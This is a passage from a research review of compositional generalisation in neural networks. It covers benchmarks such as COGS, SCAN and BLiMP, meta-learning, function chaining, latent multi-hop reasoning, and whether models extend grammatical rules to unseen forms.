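| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | Big dogs a1 a bone … | 92.4% |

The dataset in the first row has 60% more sentences than the original COGS but gives no higher accuracy, which rules out dataset size as the cause. Adding verb tenses is another check, because it doesn't make noun phrases more diverse and so should make little difference. It raised accuracy by four points, less than half the standard deviation between training runs.

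Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the difficulty lay in superficial details of the formulas, such as which variable numbers appear with prepositional phrases. They raised accuracy from zero to 24.7% by adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to the training data. When Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy reached 32.0% with these phrases in both subjects and objects, but only 0.2% with them in subjects alone. If position were the problem, adding them to subjects alone should have been enough. A model also seems to need to see the new phrases in the same positions as the prepositional ones to learn that the two are interchangeable.

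The SCAN experiments compared words and structures more directly. Moisio and colleagues built 120 variants of the dataset, nearly all of similar size, and varied the number of verbs, of verb-phrase patterns, and of larger patterns that rearrange three verb phrases. They held out one item of each type, except for a single simple example. For both the verb and the structures, accuracy was around 0–3% when the training data had little diversity in the relevant type, and rose to between 60% and 90% when it had more. But diversity in other types could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns reduced accuracy on the held-out verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

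Results on SLOG were more modest. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more diverse noun phrases. Accuracy on some sentences with clauses nested in the middle rose from near zero to about 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%. Superficial changes also affected results. For questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", changing only the order of terms in the formula reduced a common error from 63.2% of outputs to 18.1%.

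These results are strong evidence against the architectural explanation, because the same kind of transformer improved from 1.7% to 92.4% accuracy without ever seeing a prepositional phrase in a subject. They also show that models can solve a test that is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard. Accuracy usually levelled off below 100%, so the results do not show that enough diversity would make transformers perfectly systematic. Moisio and colleagues think the gap between new words and new structures is probably insignificant in models trained on real text, but their experiments used only small models and artificial data.

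Moisio and colleagues' results also conflict with the compound-divergence account. In the SCAN variants, more type diversity meant higher compound divergence, because the training set contained more combinations that the test set lacked. Accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations of 0.89 to 0.96), whereas Keysers and colleagues had found a strong negative correlation. Both findings can be correct, because the two teams increased divergence in different ways. In CFQ, higher divergence mostly means that the test contains more unfamiliar combinations, while Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and broadened the training data. Atom divergence also rose in their experiments, while CFQ's hard splits keep it low. Compound divergence alone is therefore not enough to determine how hard a test is.

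### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on a long series of different languages, instead of making one language more diverse. Their method is called meta-learning for compositionality.

1. A program invents a small language. Four of its words each stand for a coloured circle, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles of neighbouring words.
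2. The program writes 14 study examples, which pair phrases with the correct circles, and 10 new phrases as queries. No phrase or answer has more than eight symbols.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as a single input, and it outputs a sequence of circles.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the desired answer more likely. The study phrases also serve as queries, so the network learns to copy answers that it has already been given.
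5. The process repeats with new languages, for a total of 100,000. Word meanings keep changing, so memorising them doesn't help.
6. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network has to interpret a language it has never seen from the study examples alone.

Lake and Baroni compared the network with people using a language in which "dax" means red, "lug" means blue and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Twenty-five people gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled from its predicted probabilities, and 100% when it gave its most likely answer. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because its training included typical human errors at about the rate people make them. A second version, "algebraic only", was trained only on correct answers.

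A variant of the method reduced the error rate to at most 0.22% on three SCAN splits and to 0.87% on the lexical cases in COGS. It got every item wrong on the three structural cases in COGS and on SCAN's test of longer sequences. Lake and Baroni classed these as problems of productivity, which they consider largely distinct from systematicity.

### Failures within the trained range

Lake and Baroni wrote in their abstract that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Critics soon disputed this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reported several examples that the network could not handle reliably. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the algebraic version on 100 randomly generated queries, using the same rules as the human experiment and every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right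 on 25. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when the word left out of the function examples meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and confirmed that it does well on Lake and Baroni's benchmark, answering 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. But they found that 178 of the benchmark's 200 languages use a combination of three rule forms that also occurs in training, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the network can handle new word meanings in familiar structures.

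When Willkomm and colleagues varied the length of the query, accuracy fell from 98.4% with two-word inputs to 64.5% with eight-word inputs. Short inputs are much more common in training, but all of these lengths occur there, so the failure is separate from transformers' general difficulty with inputs longer than any in training. The network still reproduced the study examples almost perfectly at these lengths, so it had not lost the ability to read or write longer sequences.

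The most telling failure came when Willkomm and colleagues alternated two rules, f, which reverses the order of its arguments, and g, which preserves it. The study examples showed how to combine the rules, and each query then applied them three times in alternation. The network got none of the fgf queries right and only 2.6% of the gfg queries. Willkomm and colleagues also tested the parts separately, posing the inner expression as its own query and then the outer application with the inner expression's correct result filled in. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of the fgf cases and 100% of the gfg cases. It also correctly answered every fff query, which were the same length, and most of its wrong answers to fgf were what fff would have produced.

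Lake and Baroni's original algebraic network showed the same pattern, so neither the retraining nor the human-like errors in the training data can explain it. Other researchers have also reported large language models getting the parts right but the whole wrong.

The network did succeed with some new rules. It reached 95% accuracy on rules that paired a familiar arrangement of arguments with an output pattern it had seen in training only with other arrangements, compared with 96% on rules of a kind it had practised. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures and does not infer general rules. However, they base this on the network's behaviour and did not examine how it computes its answers.

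### How much of Lake and Baroni's claim survives?

Lake and Baroni had predicted some of these failures. They wrote that the method works when a new language resembles those in training, but does not automatically handle forms of generalisation the network has not practised. Their prediction covers the collapse on inputs longer than eight words and most failures on unfamiliar kinds of rule, but not the failed chains, where the rules, lengths and language were all within the range of training.

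A better defence is that Lake and Baroni claimed human-like systematicity, and people make mistakes too. Nobody has tested people on the two-rule chains or the unfamiliar kinds of rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on their tests, but they did not run that experiment. Until someone does, Lake and Baroni have shown only that the network matches human performance on one task. Their result does not provide the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted of why systematicity is guaranteed.

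There is also independent evidence that meta-learning can help. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network inferred rules from examples in its input and applied them to combinations of colours and animals that the examples did not include. Lake and Baroni suggest training large language models by alternating similar practice with ordinary next-word prediction. Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt that broad training alone is enough, since GPT-4, which had no special training of this kind, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023.

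It is unclear whether more varied training would fix the failed chains. Moisio and colleagues found that adding other structures of the same type helped models with one they had never seen in that position, which gives some reason for optimism. Goodale and Mascarenhas had less success when they varied the rules in Lake and Baroni's training data. A network trained to repeat a sequence two, three, five, six, seven or eight times could not reliably learn to repeat it four times, and when all the lengths were equally common, the network struggled to generalise at all. Willkomm and colleagues say their tests could be used to check whether meta-training on a wider range of languages leaves the failure in place or only shifts it to other cases.

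## Can models chain functions or facts they learned separately?

Lake and Baroni's network could apply two rules separately but failed when a query alternated them. Other researchers study chaining by itself, without sentences to interpret. They give a model an input and a list of functions to apply to it in order.

Suppose one function keeps only the vowels in a string and another moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. If the vowel function goes first, "planet" becomes "ae" and then "bf". In the opposite order, it becomes "qmbofu" and then "ou". Six functions like these can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 chains of three, or 120 if no function appears twice. Researchers train a model on most of the chains and test it on the rest. Every function in the test also appears in the training data, but the test chains could not appear there.

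Results depend heavily on whether training includes intermediate results. A direct model is trained on only the chain of functions, the input "planet" and the final output "bf". A step-by-step model is also trained on the intermediate result "ae", and at test time it writes out each intermediate result before the next, much as in a chain of thought.

Early findings were mixed. Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers did worse on some multi-step problems, such as dynamic programming, as the problems became more complex. In other studies, models that answered directly handled new chains perfectly with one set of functions or chain length but poorly with another.

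### Different chains with the same effect

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) identified the test data as a cause of these contradictions. They trained small transformers on two sets of six functions. One set contained string operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. The other contained random ciphers, each of which replaces every letter with a different one according to a fixed table. No chain used a function twice, so each set had 720 chains of six. They trained the models on 80% of the chains of a given length and tested them on the rest.

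Direct models solved none of the new cipher chains, even those with only two ciphers, although they were 90–100% accurate on new input strings for the training chains. They did much better on the string operations, especially with chains of four to six functions. When Pruthi and colleagues added a seventh function, which leaves its input unchanged, to the ciphers, direct models became nearly perfect on new cipher chains too. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect in all these conditions.

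The explanation is composition equivalence, where two different chains give the same output for every input in some set. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting that single letter. A direct model that has learned the overall effect of one chain can reuse it for the other without working through the steps. This shortcut doesn't work for random ciphers, because each order of ciphers has a different overall effect. Adding the do-nothing function creates equivalent chains, since it can go in any of seven positions in a chain of six ciphers without affecting the result.

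Pruthi and colleagues then varied how many test chains had an equivalent in training. For the string operations, they ran every chain on 1,000 random inputs and grouped chains that gave the same output on at least 1% of them. Direct models were 0.4% accurate when no test chain shared a group with a training chain, 10.0% when half did and 78.2% when all did. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained model, on the same task.

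The 1% threshold is loose, but a stricter one misses partial matches between test and training chains. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement to count two chains as equivalent, accuracy was 84% on a test that supposedly shared no equivalents with training. Many test chains still matched a training chain on a large share of inputs, which was enough to raise the score.

The loose threshold produced only 14 groups for chains of six, and chains in the same group often ended with the same functions. Withholding a whole group therefore also withheld certain endings, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The cipher experiment avoided this problem by splitting the chains at random, and direct models still scored zero. A transformer with 12 layers instead of three gave similar results, so the small models' lack of depth is probably not the cause.

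These findings cast doubt on many earlier reports that direct models can generalise to new chains. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues reported limited success with functions much like the ciphers. Pruthi and colleagues think the earlier study probably got this result because it averaged accuracy over trained and untrained chains, and padded short chains with functions that leave their input unchanged. They propose counting a test chain as new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training chain.

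### Familiar functions in unfamiliar positions

The random splits also made the test easy in another way, because each function appeared about equally often in every position. Pruthi and colleagues use "module coverage" for the extent to which the training data include each function in the positions and next to the neighbours that it has in the test. They measure the mismatch in positions as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

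Here k is the length of the chain and Tⱼ is the function in position j. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as functions that were rare in that position in training appear there more often in the test. If sorting comes first in 90% of training chains and the vowel function in 10%, and the test reverses these shares, the divergence for the first position is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. A similar measure compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

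Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, and this time it fell for step-by-step models too. Skewed sampling also left fewer distinct chains in training, which explained part of the fall, but a clear effect remained after Pruthi and colleagues controlled for this. Unfamiliar pairs reduced accuracy less on the ciphers, where step-by-step models performed well until some pairs were almost or entirely missing from training.

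Equivalent chains can also undermine step-by-step training. On the string operations, step-by-step models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result but still gave the right final answer, which suggests they had learned a shortcut around the steps. With the ciphers, models got the final answer right exactly as often as they got the full sequence of steps right.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters for real programs by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on a part of LiveCodeBench in which a model reads a program and predicts its output. LiveCodeBench contains several solutions to each contest problem, which do the same thing with different code. The researchers chose nine functions with six solutions each and moved four of the six solutions for some or all of these functions into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially, while fine-tuning without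 any of the nine functions helped only slightly. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not simply associating names with outputs.

This is weaker evidence than the cipher experiment. Real solutions differ in length, libraries and structure, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gain. Performance on a few functions also improved when the training data contained no solutions to them. But the result fits Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that paraphrased test items can raise scores, since a model can learn the same thing from two solutions that share little text.

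### Can scale produce compositional generalisation?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about networks that learn only from final outputs. They studied compositional task families, in which each task combines up to K modules from a set of M. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with K, but a short program can generate them all. In their main family, each module is a matrix of numbers, and a task computes

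f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₘ zₘ Θₘ x)

Here x is the input, Θₘ is the matrix for module m, and zₘ is the module's strength, which is zero if the task does not use that module. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is an output matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce f(x) for tasks that were not in its training data.

Most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of simple units, each connected to every unit in the next layer. They generalised better as the number of tasks and the size of the network increased. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, sufficiently large networks had an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks, where 1 is perfect. This held for six ways of describing the task, including naming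 the modules in a sentence and giving a set of worked examples.

It was not obvious that larger networks would do better, because they can also memorise more training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron can approximate any task in this family to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, where M is the number of modules. For a given error, the number of neurons therefore needs to grow only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would require exponential growth. As Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that training will find such an efficient solution.

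They also looked for signs of this solution inside the networks. In those that generalised, a linear readout of the activations could identify which modules a task used. In networks that generalised poorly, the deeper layers had lost some of this information, even when the input included it explicitly.

Scale was not enough when the training tasks covered the modules poorly. Every module has to appear in training, and the tasks need connected support, meaning that no group of modules appears only in tasks with other members of the same group. If some training tasks combine modules A and B and the rest combine C and D, the two pairs are disconnected, but adding a task that combines B and C connects them. Redhardt and colleagues prove that without connected support, different sets of modules can produce identical training data but different outputs on the held-out tasks. Their networks generalised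 worse without it. Generalisation also suffered when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

These results are compatible with Pruthi and colleagues' scores of zero. Equivalent tasks cannot explain Redhardt and colleagues' success, because their definition requires different combinations of modules to produce different tasks. But their main family of tasks adds modules together, so order doesn't matter and the network can process all the modules at once. In a chain of ciphers, each function needs the output of the one before it, and a direct model has to work out that output without seeing it in training. The experiments also differed in scale. Redhardt and colleagues used up to 32 modules and more than 100,000 tasks, while Pruthi and colleagues used six functions and 720 chains of six. It is unclear whether direct models would learn to chain ciphers if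 they trained on many more of them.

Redhardt and colleagues report that transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons, but most of their evidence concerns perceptrons, and all the scaling experiments used synthetic tasks. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments are the closer comparison for problems that have to be solved in sequence.

### Two-hop questions

Facts can form chains too. To answer "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", a model has to recall who the friend is and then that person's date of birth. This is a two-hop question, and the unnamed friend is the bridge entity. Language models usually answer such questions correctly if they can write down the friend's name first. Researchers are therefore more interested in latent two-hop reasoning, where the model has to answer immediately.

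Chaining is hard to test with real facts because a model may be able to answer correctly without it. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer correctly just because her name and "United States" often appear in the same texts. To prevent this, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

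In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts, each three tokens long. After very long training, the models learned to combine two facts internally (such late learning is called grokking), but this ability did not extend to out-of-distribution examples.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested larger pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, to teach the models how to combine facts. They tested the models on the same kind of question about the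 other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct answer no higher probability than a random answer from the test set, so they had not made even partial progress.

The order in which a transformer stores facts may contribute to the failure, but does not seem to fully explain it. A transformer processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to learn the first facts in its early layers and the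 second facts in later ones, but this did not help. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally did not help either.

Other conditions gave better results.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
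| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% |

When the facts share a document, a model might learn a direct link from Russ to Showing without using Hay. The last row is better evidence of two-hop reasoning. In that test, Llama learned only facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and had to answer questions about the language's creator or release year. It could not have already learned a direct link from the people to the answers, because the people were invented. Llama answered direct questions about the real-world facts correctly only about 65% of the time, so missing knowledge explains some of the errors but far from all of them.

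Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to represent Hay as an answer when it learns about Russ, and that this representation doesn't work as the starting point for another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a remedy based on a similar idea, a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly so that they share a common format. The mismatch alone doesn't explain why the models succeeded when only one of the facts was invented.

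### Must a model have seen similar chains?

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small language models on them from scratch. The pretraining data included single facts about everyone, but two-hop statements about only one group of people. Each person's friend and enemy came from their own group.

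Without two-hop statements in pretraining, the models answered nearly all the one-hop questions correctly and almost none of the two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of presenting two-hop statements. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the exposed group who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions. For the unexposed group, accuracy never exceeded 2%. In the exposed group, statements that omitted the bridge entity improved accuracy on their own, but statements that named it did not.

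The 76% may overstate the models' reasoning ability, because the pretraining data contained two-hop statements about those people that the models may have partly remembered. In several conditions the models also forgot many one-hop facts about the unexposed group, which explains some of the failures. But with the best data, they answered 82% of that group's one-hop questions correctly and only about 1% of its two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

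All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show that exposure is always necessary. Karmim and colleagues argue that greater size would not help, but they tested this only on the models without the extra data. They also leave open whether ordinary long documents, in which related facts often appear together, can have the same effect as explicit two-hop statements.

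### Recent progress in large models

Larger models can learn latent two-hop reasoning, though it emerges slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests an especially simple version on eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best transformers reached about 50% accuracy, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

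The strongest commercial models do much better, even with facts they have to recall. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The questions link facts that are unlikely to appear together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
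|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance with four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are unrelated to the question but give the model more tokens to process before it answers, and adding them raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Gemini's results are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt had to use a workaround and thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned out of view.

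By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 invented prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. In four of the prompts, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each of the four prompts describes the city less directly than the one before.

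| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used few prompts, but the gap is large and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

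Astra's architecture may explain some of this. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed these reports. A second pass would give the model another chance to look up a fact stored in an early layer after it has identified the bridge entity.

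These successes are consistent with Karmim and colleagues' results, because the questions concern famous people, places and elements. Web text often refers to such things indirectly, as in "the city where Einstein was born", so the models have probably seen many of the indirect references that were missing for the invented people. Balesni and colleagues' partial success also fits this explanation, since the person was new but the programming language was well known. A stronger test would be to teach a model like Astra two new facts in separate documents and ask it to combine them without writing out its reasoning.

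## Do models extend grammatical rules to forms they have never seen?

To test grammatical generalisation, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Unlike datasets such as COGS, these tests do not need an agreed meaning for every sentence, so, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, they are easier to run on models that learn from text alone.

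### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small way, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, contains 67 sets of such pairs, all generated from templates.

The two sentences have to match closely because probability also depends on what a sentence says. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model this by supposing that a writer first chooses a message m and then expresses it, occasionally with an error. If the chance of an error is ε and there are K possible errors, the correct sentence s and a version s′ with one error have probabilities of roughly

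P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) (ε / K) P(m)

The grammatical form is K/ε times as probable as the ungrammatical one, whatever the message. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, "The moon emerges" is 1,000 times as probable as "The moon emerge".

Suppose "emerge" is 1,000 times as probable after "The moons" as after "The moon", but people write about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several. "The moons emerge" is then only a fifth as probable as the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". GPT-2 does give "The moons emerge" the lower probability, but this reflects how often people write about one moon rather than several, and is weak evidence about GPT-2's grammar.

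Critics such as Leivada and colleagues object that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. They argue that if a model knew the grammar, some probability threshold should separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with perfect grammar would have no such threshold, because the messages that sentences convey vary so much in probability. Their results on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese fit this account. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a worse test, since a model could have learned the grammar without learning what "grammatical" means.

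### Removing a construction from the training data

A model may pass a minimal-pair test simply because its training data contained many similar sentences. In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove every sentence they can find with a given construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that construction.

*Filtered Corpus Training* (Patil et al., 2024) tested transformers on 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP after removing the relevant constructions from their training data. The models had about 67 million parameters and learned from about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia. For a few phenomena, such as the passive, the filter removed the construction only where it occurred with BLiMP's own words, which made the test easier. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the effects of removal as generally modest. The models must therefore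 have learned much of the grammar from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but are still informative about it.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked for evidence that models extend grammatical rules to unseen forms. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural noun. They trained transformers on a corpus of 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, and found 2,448 such phrases in it. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

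Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction still passed 47%. The search for examples to remove might have missed a few, so Misra and Mahowald also added 300 scrambled phrases to the corpus to test how much models could learn from a small number of remaining examples. The added phrases made almost no difference.

Removing related phrases as well, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go", made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a large amount of unrelated text had much less effect. The related phrases probably helped because they also treat a plural quantity as a single unit. However, the models' success also depended partly on word frequency. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and evening out these frequencies made the models perform worse.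 This pattern alone is not enough to pass the test, since models that only count two- or four-word sequences scored 0%.

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter, but Dai and colleagues searched for them automatically with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if a training sentence had slightly more weight. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences and retrained the model. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median of about 12 across the phenomena. Removing the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

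One test item requires a model to choose "themselves" over "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The influential sentences for this phenomenon include "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same link between subject and pronoun but no relative clause between them. Influential sentences generally shared few words with the test items but often shared part of their structure. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. The largest drops also tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

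### How much can a model learn from a child's share of text?

Linguists have long debated whether children hear enough evidence to learn certain rules, or must be born with some knowledge of grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests four of the classic cases on models trained on 10 to 100 million words, mostly speech transcripts and simple stories. The table gives accuracy after 50 million words, where chance is 50%. A 5-gram model predicts each word from only the four before it.

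| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentence | Transformer, direct evidence kept | Transformer, direct evidence removed | 5-gram model, direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 76.2% | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. / The boy said the girl likes himself. | 62.1% | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 54.1% | 53.8% | 56.9% |
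| When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 75.2% | 84.9% | 74.6% |

Removing the direct evidence made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn all four patterns to some degree from indirect evidence, although less efficiently than children. The first two rows support this conclusion best. In the third, the transformer was barely above chance and did worse than the 5-gram model. In the fourth, both models did well. Neither score is good evidence that the transformer learned a rule about sentence structure.

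GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the same benchmark. Large models have evidently mastered these patterns. However, GPT-5.4's training data almost certainly included direct examples, so its score does not show that it generalised.

A model can also learn a form without its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a child-sized corpus learned some of the formal constraints on "let alone", as in "He can't walk, let alone run". The models scored 4.9% on a test of what the phrase implies, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4.1.

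### Word order or sentence structure?

Researchers can also test which of two rules a model adopts when its training data fit both. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The newts do see my yak" into "Do the newts see my yak?" Two rules fit every question in the training data: move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule), or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front (the hierarchical rule). They then gave the networks sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle".

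- The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- The linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The rule a network learned depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. In one design, the share of hierarchical answers ranged from 17% to 90% when only the random starting weights and the order of the examples changed. Only networks given each sentence's correct grammatical tree learned the hierarchical rule both in this task and in a second one, changing the tense of verbs. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require an architecture with sentence structure built in, at least when a model learns from text alone.

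Later studies found that ordinary transformers can learn the hierarchical rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that they can learn it long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence has stopped improving, so earlier experiments may have stopped training too soon. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five training objectives and links learning the rule to ordinary next-word prediction.

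Similar delays occur in ordinary pretraining. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was at least 70% on 19 of BLiMP's 67 datasets within the first 300 training steps. It reached 80% on another 21 only later, and stayed below 80% on the remaining 27.

The training data can determine which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the ambiguous questions and varied a second task, in which the model simply copies a statement. Some statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and others had clauses only at the end. The copying task never shows how to turn such a statement into a question, but models that copied statements with clauses in the middle strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Without those statements, the model failed to learn the rule in all 50 training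 runs. Their explanation is that a clause in the middle separates a verb from its subject, so a model that tracks sentence structure predicts the words more efficiently than one that relies on nearby words.

When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs fluctuated between the rules throughout training. The runs that settled scored either 100% or 0% on the new questions, although every run scored perfectly on familiar ones. Models needed varied sentence structures to settle on either rule, and with too little variety they memorised particular patterns instead.

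The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, which counts against McCoy and colleagues' conclusion. But these experiments use a vocabulary of 72 words. Natural text also contains clauses in the middle of sentences, and Yang and colleagues' transformers were still close to chance on questions of this kind after training on 50 million words.

### Invented words

Rules of word form are easier to test with invented words. In Jean Berko's 1958 wug test, people inflect words such as "wug", so someone who answers "wugs" cannot have memorised the plural.

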